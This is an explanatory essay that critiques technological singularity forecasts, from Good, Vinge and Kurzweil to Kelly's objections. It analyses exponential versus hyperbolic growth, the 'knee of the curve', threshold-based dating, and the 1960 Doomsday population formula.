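# Criticisms of technological singularity forecasts: exponential progress and the unpredictable uses of technology

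## What does a singularity forecast claim?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by machines smarter than people, becomes so fast or so deep that it transforms human life. A singularity forecast is a claim that such a point will come, usually with a date. Forecasters base this claim on past trends, mostly in computing, or on a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and by 2026 some heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies were saying that the singularity had already begun.

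Critics have attacked singularity forecasts on many grounds. Two of their objections challenge the forecasters' reasoning by arguing that an accelerating curve does not by itself determine when a transformation begins, and that nobody can infer how a technology will be used from what its inventors intended. The strength of each objection depends on the forecast, because forecasters have not all made the same claim.

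### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term "singularity" goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased in a 1958 tribute. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes Ulam's account of their conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark gives no date or mechanism and does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

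The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good thought it more probable than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, but that date doesn't follow from his argument, whose premises concern what a very capable machine could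 do once it exists.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, added the claim that past the singularity "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote about the singularity in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, comparing the transition to the centre of a black hole, and argued the case at length ten years later at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He thought the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would cause the singularity. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and Vinge expected faster minds to bring a comparable jump in speed.

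Vinge still gave a range of dates. Relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. In a world without a singularity, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of design work. People would own some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up".

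The American inventor Ray Kurzweil bases his forecast on the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each technology helps to build the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives a small model of the process, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys and W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. V is proportional to W, and W accumulates at a rate proportional to V, since better computers help engineers to design the next ones. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, dW/dt = cW, which gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too, so that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to spending times V. The percentage growth rate then rises over time, and he calls the result double exponential growth.

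As evidence, Kurzweil cited a doubling time for computing power per dollar of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2001. His later figures fit the simpler model better, because the doubling time did not keep shrinking. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, and he puts the doubling time at about sixteen months.

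In Kurzweil's account, progress with each approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, speeds up, slows down and eventually stops. A new approach then takes over, and the overall exponential growth continues. This had already happened four times since the mechanical calculators of the 1890 United States census, and he expected transistor shrinking to end no later than 2019. He also held that the general rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times and so on up to ten at 1,024 times add up to the equivalent of 20,460 years.

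Kurzweil's forecast has two dates, which people often confuse. He expects human-level AI by 2029, as judged by the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it in text cannot tell it from a person. He expects the singularity itself in 2045. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. By then, he expects people to have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. He repeated both dates in 2024.

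### Three claims under one name

Good described a feedback loop, Vinge a limit to prediction, and Kurzweil a smooth trend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who defends a version of Good's argument, separated these three schools of thought in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He attributed to each a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
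|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can date new technologies with fair precision |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from the past | Only an equally smart mind could foresee what they will do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
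| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | The loop runs away and produces minds far beyond the human level before it meets physical limits |

According to Yudkowsky, the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts both the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out such predictions, and the strong explosion claim, which holds that progress would stop following the old curve and run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

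In Yudkowsky's statement of the explosion claim, each improvement in intelligence must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Call that average k. If k is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, then 0.73, and the whole chain totals ten improvements, including the first. If k is 1.1, the chain never stops growing. Good's premises establish that a very capable machine could design a better one, but not that k exceeds one. Much of the later dispute over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable AI systems, is about the value of k. Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides this loop into improvements in AI software, chip technology and chip production, and notes that the software loop has the shortest delays and the building of new chip factories the longest.

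Yudkowsky's scheme is better for classifying claims than people, because one person can combine several of the claims. Vinge took his dates from a hardware trend and his mechanism from Good. Kurzweil also expects machines to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, but he rejects the absolute limit to prediction. In 2005 he wrote that people can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, though in 2024 he conceded that nobody can describe it with confidence. Since the claims are separate, an objection can refute one without affecting the others. If chips stopped improving, for example, dates based on hardware trends would no longer hold, but the premises Good stated in 1965 would be unaffected.

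Some well-known objections have little to do with forecasting. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle argued that computers like today's cannot think or understand, and Vinge conceded that if they were right, the singularity might never come. Others dismiss belief in the singularity as a religion for engineers, a remark about the believers that doesn't answer their arguments.

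### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Writers on both sides use "exponential" loosely for anything that speeds up. This blurs the differences between three kinds of growth, which determine whether a curve can imply a date for the singularity.

In exponential growth, a quantity grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its doubling time stays the same. With a doubling time of four years, a quantity that starts at 1 reaches 2 after four years, 4 after eight and 8 after twelve. The equation is dx/dt = rx, where x is the quantity and r is the constant growth rate. The quantity eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

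Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth. Its doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, the first doubling takes sixteen years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The quantity is 2 in year 16, 4 in year 24, 8 in year 28, 16 in year 30 and 32 in year 31. Since 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 and so on add up to 32, infinitely many doublings fit in before year 32. The curve is x = 32/(32 − t), and its growth is proportional to the square of the quantity (dx/dt = rx²). Year 32 is a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point where the formula breaks down because it requires dividing by zero.

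A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. For example, a quantity that starts at 1, nearly doubles each period at first, and has a ceiling of 100 runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91 (rounded). The curve follows the equation dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where x is the quantity, r sets its growth rate, and K is the ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to one, so the early values are close to those of exponential growth.

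Of the three curves, only the hyperbolic one contains a date that can be calculated from the curve alone. Kurzweil's curve is not hyperbolic, and even his double exponential, whose doubling time shrinks, stays finite at every date. In 2005 he used the function y = 1/x to explain what a mathematical singularity is, but added that the growth rates of technology would remain finite, though so extreme that the curve would look vertical to people today. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor. The date 2045 therefore has to come from some level on the curve that he has reason to single out, rather than from the curve's shape.

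### The four steps of a dated forecast

A forecast that reads a date off a trend goes through four steps, whether or not its author sets them out:

1. Some measured quantity has grown steadily.
2. It will go on growing in the same way.
3. When it crosses a certain threshold, a transformation in how people live and work begins.
4. That transformation will have a certain content.

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045, and the reconstruction fits this form closely. The measured quantity is the computing power that $1,000 buys. Continued growth would bring it to about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil assumes that the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing by the early 2030s, and he estimates the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶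 calculations per second. A year's production of new computers would therefore roughly equal the brainpower of humanity in the early 2030s. Kurzweil places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when a year's production would have a billion times the brainpower of humanity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough. The forecast's content includes nanoscale robots in the capillaries of the brain, the reversal of ageing, and a life spent increasingly in virtual environments.

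Objections to the first step concern which quantity to measure. Computing power per dollar is easy to measure, but it isn't the same as technological progress. To track progress as a whole, Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and shows that the gaps between them shrink. Someone has to choose those milestones, and their choices could be biased. Kurzweil answers that fifteen lists from different sources show the same acceleration. This addresses the bias of a single author, but all the compilers may have remembered recent events better than distant ones.

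Critics who expect physical, economic or scientific limits dispute the second step. They think the curve is logistic and has yet to bend. Kurzweil replies by pointing to the succession of technologies described above, each with its own S-curve. Good's argument uses neither this step nor the one before it, since he infers the explosion from a feedback loop and needs no past trend. The corresponding objection to him is that k may be less than one.

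At the third step, critics ask why the transformation should begin at one level of the quantity and not another. AI Impacts finds it unclear why computers a billion times as powerful as all human brains would transform life, as Kurzweil claims, but computers that merely equal them would not. The group allows that the higher figure might make sense as a latest possible date. In Kurzweil's favourite illustration, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of a lake, and seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, they cover all of it. The lake's owner could work out the day in advance because he can measure the lake, but nobody has a comparable measurement of how much computing power it would take to transform human life. A second objection is that diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions and the changes they make in order to use it,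 takes time. People's lives may therefore change later than a forecast says, even if it correctly dates the machine's abilities.

The argument about unpredictable uses applies to the fourth step. Inventors have often been wrong about what people would do with their inventions, and a forecaster who describes life in 2045 has to guess how people will use machines that nobody has built. The argument is weaker against a forecast that predicts only some drastic change. Vinge's forecast barely includes the fourth step, because he considers the content of that change unknowable.

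The predicted date depends on the first three steps being right, and the description of the world after that date depends on all four. If, for illustration, each step has an 80 percent chance of being right when the ones before it are right, the date has about a 51 percent chance of being right, and the date and description together have about a 41 percent chance. A critic can therefore accept the trend, and even its continuation for decades, and still think a forecast is more likely wrong than right.

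## Does an exponential curve show when a transformation begins?

The third step of a dated forecast is to find the point on the curve at which the transformation begins, and the shape of the curve seems to show it. On an ordinary chart, exponential growth runs almost flat for a long time, bends, and then climbs almost straight up. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, called the bend the "knee of the curve" and defined it as the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He thought information technology was just beginning to reach the knee and would grow explosively shortly afterwards. In *The 21st Century* he likewise wrote that exponential trends stay close to zero for a very long time before the knee. If the knee were a real feature of the curve, a forecaster could use it to date the start of the transformation without knowing what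 the technology does.

### Why an exponential has no knee

The bend is there on the chart, but its position depends on how someone has drawn the chart. Write T for the doubling time and x₀ for the value at time zero, so that x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T). The value s years after any time t is then

x(t + s) = x₀ · 2^((t + s)/T) = 2^(s/T) · x(t).

The multiplier 2^(s/T) is the same for every t, so moving s years along the curve has the same effect as multiplying every value by a constant. Relabelling the vertical axis undoes that multiplication. Any two stretches covering the same number of years therefore have the same shape and differ only in their labels. If one stretch has a knee, every other stretch of that length has one too, so the knee cannot show when a transformation begins.

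A quantity that doubles every two years and stands at 1 in 1976 reaches 32,768 in 2006 and 33,554,432 in 2026. If one analyst plots the thirty years up to 2006 and another plots the thirty years up to 2026, and each ends the vertical axis at the last value, the two curves are identical.

| Height of the curve as a share of the whole chart | Year on the chart that ends in 2006 | Year on the chart that ends in 2026 |
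|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2006 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2004 | 2024 |
| 25% | 2002 | 2022 |
| 6% | 1998 | 2018 |
| 3% | 1996 | 2016 |
| 0.1% | 1986 | 2006 |

Suppose both analysts put the knee where the line first climbs at 45 degrees on a square chart. The first finds it in early 1999 and the second in early 2019, each about seven years before the chart's right-hand edge. The first analyst sees the line rising steeply in 2006, but on the second analyst's chart that year is deep in the flat part. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same data form a straight line with no knee.

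This proof does not apply directly to Kurzweil's double exponential, because its percentage growth rate rises over time. But that growth rate is itself exponential, so by the same proof it has no knee.

A blog post of September 2005, *singularity is near*, pointed out that the knee of an exponential curve always appears near the right edge of the chart, so viewers always think it has just occurred. The blogger had searched Google for a definition of the knee and found none. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter repeated the objection in a 2006 talk, *Trying to Muse Rationally About the Singularity Scenario*, and added that an exponential trend in technology is not a law like those of physics. For *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis drew one exponential at four vertical scales. A viewer might put the knee at time 70 on the coarsest chart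 and at time 7 on the finest.

Kurzweil's illustration of the knee of an exponential curve has a vertical axis that ends at 160. If the axis ended at 160,000, the curve would look flat at the point he labelled. Modis concluded that a knee can only be a level that most observers regard as high. He noted that an S-curve, by contrast, has a ceiling and a midpoint to measure from.

### Kelly's argument that the singularity is always near

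Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, drew a broader conclusion from the same mathematics. He posted *The Singularity Is Always Near* in 2006 and reposted it in 2026 because he thought people still believed they were living through a singularity. The essay makes four objections, two of which do not concern curves. One of those two is that superhuman AI would not guarantee the immortality Kurzweil hopes for, since people's selves may not be portable and intelligence alone may not defeat death quickly.

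Kelly also questions Good's feedback loop. He distinguishes minds that can imagine another kind of intelligence but cannot build one, minds that can build their equals, and minds that can build something clever enough to build something cleverer still. The loop needs minds of the last kind, and Kelly says people only assume that theirs qualify. He reckons that a chimpanzee is hundreds of times smarter than an ant, yet it cannot make a mind smarter than its own. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replies that chimpanzees lack the prerequisites for technology, whereas a few small genetic changes gave humans a larger cortex and a more useful hand. He adds that scientists have already modelled some of the brain's processes. His reply explains why humans build computers and chimpanzees don't, but it is still an assumption that humans can build the first mind in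 Good's series.

Kelly's third objection is that an exponential curve drawn on ordinary axes looks nearly vertical at its right-hand end, wherever that end is. Anyone who takes the near-vertical stretch for the singularity would therefore think it was close at any time in history. Kelly writes that the singularity "has always been 'near', and will always be 'near.'"

Philip Winston redrew the curve to show this, and Kelly added the drawings to his essay. In the first panel, progress becomes vertical thirty years ahead. Winston then extends the curve by ten years, and the point that was vertical now lies on the flat part, with a new vertical stretch to its right. He extends it twice more with the same result. If the quantity doubles every two years, each extension shrinks the old peak to 3 percent of the chart's height. With the one-year doubling time that Kurzweil used in 2005, the old peak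 shrinks to 0.1 percent.

Kelly infers that the singularity is "meaningless", but his argument shows only that nobody can date a transformation from the steepness of an exponential curve. This would defeat any forecast whose only evidence is that the curve has begun to shoot upward, but it doesn't affect a forecast that has some other reason to single out a date.

### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

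The chart Kelly discusses at most length, Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity," does not show exponential growth. Kurzweil uses it to track progress as a whole by plotting milestones. The horizontal axis shows how many years before the present a milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

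Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, noticed that the line stopped about thirty years before the present, and he extended it. Along the line, the gap between a milestone and its successor is about half the milestone's age. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the first gap is about half that long. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before Kurzweil drew the chart, and its gap is fourteen years. On the extended line, a milestone one year old would have a successor after six months, and a milestone one day old would have a successor after twelve hours. Nobody believes that epochal events now come twice a day, so the line must break before it reaches the present.

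Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if time is on a linear axis and the measured quantity is on a logarithmic one, and only if new technologies are available to continue the trend. He had drawn the chart only to show that change had accelerated. He is right about the axes, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present has no zero, so the line can approach the present forever without reaching it. But his reply also means that forecasters cannot use the chart, which he titled "Countdown to Singularity", to predict a date for the singularity.

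Both men nevertheless mistakenly described the chart as evidence of exponential growth. In exponential acceleration, the gap between milestones halves after every fixed number of years, so it shrinks but never reaches zero. On the Countdown chart, each gap is about half of the time left before a particular moment, so the growth is hyperbolic. The two are easy to confuse because the gaps do halve with each successive *milestone*. Modis, who had studied the same data, specified that the process looks exponential as a function of the milestone's number.

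### Would the chart have looked the same in 1800?

According to Kelly, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn this graph in 1800 and would have seen the singularity arriving that year. (Franklin died in 1790, but this does not affect the argument.) An invented history shows what this claim requires. Its milestones occur in 400, 1200, 1600, 1800, 1900, 1950 and 1975. The gaps are 800, 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 years, and each is half the time that remained before 2000 when the gap began. Someone who plots this history in 2000 gets Kurzweil's straight line.

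An honest chart-maker in 1800 knows the first four milestones and the three gaps between them. He divides each gap by the time from its starting milestone to 1800 and gets 57, 67 and 100 percent instead of a steady 50 percent, so his points bend away from the line. If he notices that the gaps are halving and continues the series, he expects further gaps of 100, 50, 25 years and so on, which add up to 200 years. He therefore puts the singularity in 2000, not in his own time.

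To get a straight line that ends in 1800, someone making the chart in that year would have to add milestones from his own recent past. After the year 400, the series would run 1100, 1450, 1625, 1712, 1756 and 1778, and most of those milestones would be events that later compilers thought too minor to list. Kelly's claim therefore holds for a true exponential and for a chart whose makers favour recent events, but not for a history that really does accelerate as the Countdown chart depicts. Applied to this chart, his mathematical objection becomes an accusation of bias, and the evidence for it is in how people chose the milestones.

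The biologist PZ Myers made a version of that accusation in 2009, when he wrote that Kurzweil had picked many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. Kurzweil had already offered a defence in 2005, with the combined plot of fifteen lists. The lists come from sources that include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and their points form a thicker band along the same line.

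The lists are less independent than they look. Modis compiled them for two of his articles, and he wrote that he had failed to keep all fourteen sets separate. One consisted of his own guesses. Another came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, so Modis supplied them. The other twelve lists heavily influenced both his guesses and the dates he supplied. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average, published in Modis's second article, of thirteen of the others. That leaves at most twelve independent lists. Only Sagan's covered the whole span from the big bang to the internet with its own dates. Most of the others came from specialists who concentrated on the period they studied.

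Twelve lists would still be a fair answer to Myers, since a dozen compilers are unlikely to make the same arbitrary choices, but they do not correct for a bias that all the compilers share, such as a better memory for recent events. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber warned of this bias in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), although he found that notable events do seem to come closer together as they approach a singularity in this century. Every compiler on Kurzweil's chart looked back from roughly the same date, so adding more such lists could not reveal the bias.

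The design of the chart makes the problem worse. It plots a milestone only if the next one has already happened, so the gap between the two cannot exceed the time from the first milestone to the present. The gap can be up to a million years for an event from a million years ago, but only up to thirty years for an event from thirty years ago. The points therefore lie under a falling straight line whatever happened in history. Those on the left could fall far below the line only if compilers listed closely spaced events in the deep past, which fossils and stone tools seldom allow.

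A fair test would require setting a rule for what counts as a milestone before collecting the events. Kurzweil's computing data come closer to that standard. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had earlier complained in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* that Kurzweil's "countdown" slides blended different phenomena into a single exponential history, and he asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves. Kurzweil replied that the trends became clearer as he added points, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device of 1901 had better price-performance than the devices of 2001. This is a good reply for computers, because anyone can look up what a machine cost and how fast it calculated. Someone compiling a list of milestones has no comparable way to measure whether writing was a bigger step than printing.

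### Dating by threshold

In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil agreed that "an exponential looks the same everywhere", but he also argued that the transformation starts when the curve reaches a certain height, whether or not the curve has a knee. His example is the Arpanet, the research network from which the internet grew. When it went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it went from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the later one changed the world far more.

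If a forecaster knows the threshold, the date follows from the definition of exponential growth. Let L₀ be the current level of the quantity, L* the threshold and T the doubling time. After t years the level is L₀ · 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to L* and taking logarithms to base 2 gives t/T = log₂(L*/L₀), and so

date = now + T · log₂(L*/L₀).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the current level and the threshold. If the threshold is 1,024 times the current level, reaching it takes ten doublings.

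With this formula, a large error in the threshold causes a much smaller error in the date. If the forecaster sets the threshold a thousand times too low, the true date comes about ten doublings later than predicted, since log₂(1,000) is 9.97. That is ten years with a doubling time of one year, and a little over thirteen years with the sixteen months that Kurzweil reported in 2024. If the quantity grew by a fixed amount each year instead, reaching a level a thousand times higher would take about a thousand times as long. A forecaster who relies on an exponential can therefore be badly wrong about how much computing power something requires and still name the right decade or the one next to it.

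Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power illustrate the formula. He says that several methods, which start from working recreations of particular brain regions, give estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second for reproducing the functions of the whole brain. He uses 10¹⁶ to be safe. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach the level of a brain by about 2010 and machines the size of a personal computer to do so by about 2020. The next table uses 10¹⁶ as the baseline and shows how other thresholds would change the date.

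| Threshold (calculations per second) | Doublings from 10¹⁶ | Change in date if T is 1 year | Change in date if T is 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴, his lowest estimate for one brain | −6.6 | 7 years earlier | 9 years earlier |
| 10¹⁹, a thousand times his figure | +10.0 | 10 years later | 13 years later |
| 10²⁶, his estimate for all living brains | +33.2 | 33 years later | 44 years later |

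The hundredfold disagreement among his estimates shifts the predicted date by less than a decade. Choosing one brain or all brains as the threshold shifts it much more, and measuring neurons cannot settle that choice because it depends on what would transform the world.

Errors in the doubling time, T, shift the forecast date much more, because T multiplies the whole interval. Kurzweil's date for the singularity rests on $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second in the mid-2040s. If $1,000 bought 10¹⁶ in 2020, the remaining 33 doublings have to fit into 25 years, at an average of nine months each. That is possible only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, as his double exponential implies. At a steady sixteen months, the figure Kurzweil published in 2024, the doublings would take 44 years and end in about 2064. That is nearly two decades later than in his 2005 calculation, although he kept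 the date of 2045.

### Why should anything start at the threshold?

The formula gives the date when a threshold will be reached, but the forecaster has to get the threshold from somewhere else. In the Arpanet example, Kurzweil chose both levels after the event. He reports that sceptics in the mid-1980s dismissed the network because it had only tens of thousands of nodes, although the number was doubling every year. Someone who trusted the trend could have correctly predicted tens of millions of nodes ten years later. To predict a change in how people live, they would also have needed a reason to think that ten million nodes would cause such a change and a hundred thousand would not. Those two levels are almost seven doublings apart.

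Kurzweil has a reason for using the brain as a benchmark. Human brains can do everything that people can do, and they run on a finite amount of computation, so a machine with that much computing power would have enough hardware for human-level intelligence. This is a better argument than an appeal to the shape of a curve, and it makes 10¹⁶ less arbitrary than a round number would be.

But a computer that performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second also needs suitable software, as Kurzweil himself stressed. For the software, he separately forecast that researchers would work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. In support, he argued that the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain, because the human genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. That suggests the task is finite, but it doesn't measure how fast people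 are completing it. He also said that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, but understanding of the brain doesn't necessarily grow at the same rate. The threshold formula cannot predict when the software will be ready, because nobody has a value for the current level, the required level or the doubling time.

A threshold in computing power also may not correspond to any sharp change in ability. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. They found that exponential increases in computing power went with roughly linear gains in performance. In fields like these, a machine that crosses 10¹⁶ calculations per second gains about as much from its next doubling as from its last. A program that improves at a steady rate can still pass a human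 rival on a particular day, as chess programs did, but how much that matters to other people depends on what the program does next.

Kurzweil answers that once machines can design technology as well as people, they will redesign themselves in ever faster cycles. If that is right, human-level ability is a real threshold, because a new process begins there. Good's feedback loop then explains the transformation, and the historical curve only helps estimate when the loop could begin. A trend line from the years when humans designed every chip cannot show whether each improvement a machine makes will lead to more than one further improvement. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported.

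A threshold forecast is therefore only as good as its account of what happens at the threshold. Kurzweil weakens his case by giving different accounts for two thresholds. The feedback loop is his mechanism for the lower one, where machines match human designers. But his date of 2045 depends on a much higher threshold, which he supports only with his judgement that the change would be profound enough by then.

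### Can people see a transition from within?

Kelly's fourth objection, which he considered the most important, is that great transitions do happen but people cannot perceive them while they are under way. To a neuron, he suggests, a growing brain would look like more neurons slowly gathering, and the resulting mind would be invisible. He also imagines a cave dweller by a fire who announces that they are all talking, while the others have no idea what he means. In Kelly's view, language and writing transformed human life, but the people who acquired them noticed no break. He therefore expected the next hundred years to seem ordinary until people gradually realised that something new had been there for a while.

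Kelly's examples are slow. Language developed over so many generations that nobody alive at the end could remember the beginning. Singularity forecasters predict a change within a few decades, so people could compare its start and end from memory. Some transitions have been obvious immediately. Newspaper readers in August 1945 knew at once that the atomic bomb had changed warfare. Kelly opens his essay by saying that we seem to be experiencing an event like a singularity with computers and the Web, and he calls it a "transformation in progress". He could not have written this if such changes were completely imperceptible to people living through them.

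A weaker, more plausible claim is that people get used to new conditions so quickly that their sense of living in ordinary times is poor evidence that nothing has changed. But people, unlike neurons, can record how they work, how long they live and how fast the economy grows, and compare the figures with those of earlier decades. Statisticians could therefore detect a real transformation even if everyone had grown used to it.

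The objection applies to sceptics as well as forecasters, because if nobody can recognise a transition while it is happening, neither group can know whether the singularity has begun. People's inability to perceive a change also has no bearing on whether it will occur.

Kurzweil conceded part of the point in 2006, when he agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a similar position in July 2026, when he said the singularity had arrived but described it as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

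When Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, a reader replied that the argument works for smooth exponentials but that phase transitions are not about rates of change. Water can cool at a steady rate, for example, yet it turns to ice at zero degrees Celsius. The reader thought that the rules by which people and institutions coordinate might change just as abruptly while the underlying technology improved smoothly. Kelly agreed and admitted that he had conflated such a transition with the intelligence explosion that is supposed to lead to it. He wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before the singularity.

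This exchange limits what sceptics can conclude from the exponential curve's lack of a knee. A smooth curve neither predicts an abrupt change nor rules one out.

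## Can growth faster than exponential fix a date?

Hyperbolic growth seems to let a forecaster fix a date without choosing a threshold, because its formula reaches infinity at a definite time. Good's feedback loop is a reason to expect such growth. The method is older than Good's paper. In 1960, three researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population and got a date in November 2026.

### How the exponent sets the date

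Write A for the capability of AI systems, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows according to

dA/dt = kA^r.

The constant k is the growth rate at the start, and the exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back on its own growth. If r = 1, growth is exponential. As A rises, the percentage growth rate falls if r is less than 1 and rises if r is greater than 1.

A small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^r). Adding up these times from A = 1 to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

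t* = ∫₁^∞ dA/(kA^r) = 1/(k(r − 1)).

The sum is finite only if r is greater than 1. The next table shows how much the date depends on r when k is 0.5 a year.

| Exponent r | A after one year | A after two years | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 4 years |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 20 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | never |

After one year, the curve that reaches infinity in ten years is less than 3 percent above the curve that never reaches it, so anyone whose measurements of AI capability are off by 3 percent could not tell them apart. In a faster-than-exponential forecast, an error of 0.1 in the exponent can move the date by ten years or eliminate it. Kurzweil's kind of forecast is much less sensitive to an error in its threshold.

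The economist Ihor Kendiukhov overlooks this in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020). In his model, human engineers improve AI exponentially until it matches them. The AI then takes over the engineering, and the exponent jumps to 2. Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every eighteen months, and sets the human level at a hundred times that of the machines of the day. The exponential phase then lasts ten years and the hyperbolic phase about two, so the singularity comes around 2032.

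Kendiukhov offers these numbers only as an illustration, but he finds it reassuring that a tenfold error in the human level would move the date by less than five years. That holds only if r is 2. If the exponent after the handover were 1.1 and the growth rate at the handover were the same, the final phase would last about 22 years. He shows that the wait becomes infinite as the exponent approaches 1, and he concedes that the exponent after the handover cannot be inferred from the trend during the years of human engineering.

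### Friday 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published their population forecast in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Their paper, *Doomsday*, used about two dozen estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years. The curve that fitted best was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. An exponent of 0.99 in this formula corresponds to r = 2.01 in the growth equation, so each doubling of the population roughly doubled its percentage growth rate. The three researchers explained this by cooperation. Larger populations, they argued, could work together more effectively against natural dangers.

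The table compares their formula with later estimates of the population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Later estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1995 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For an equation with three fitted numbers, it matches world population remarkably well up to the 1990s. But for early October 2026, five weeks before the forecast date, it gives more than a trillion people, while the real population is about 8.3 billion, so the forecast has already failed.

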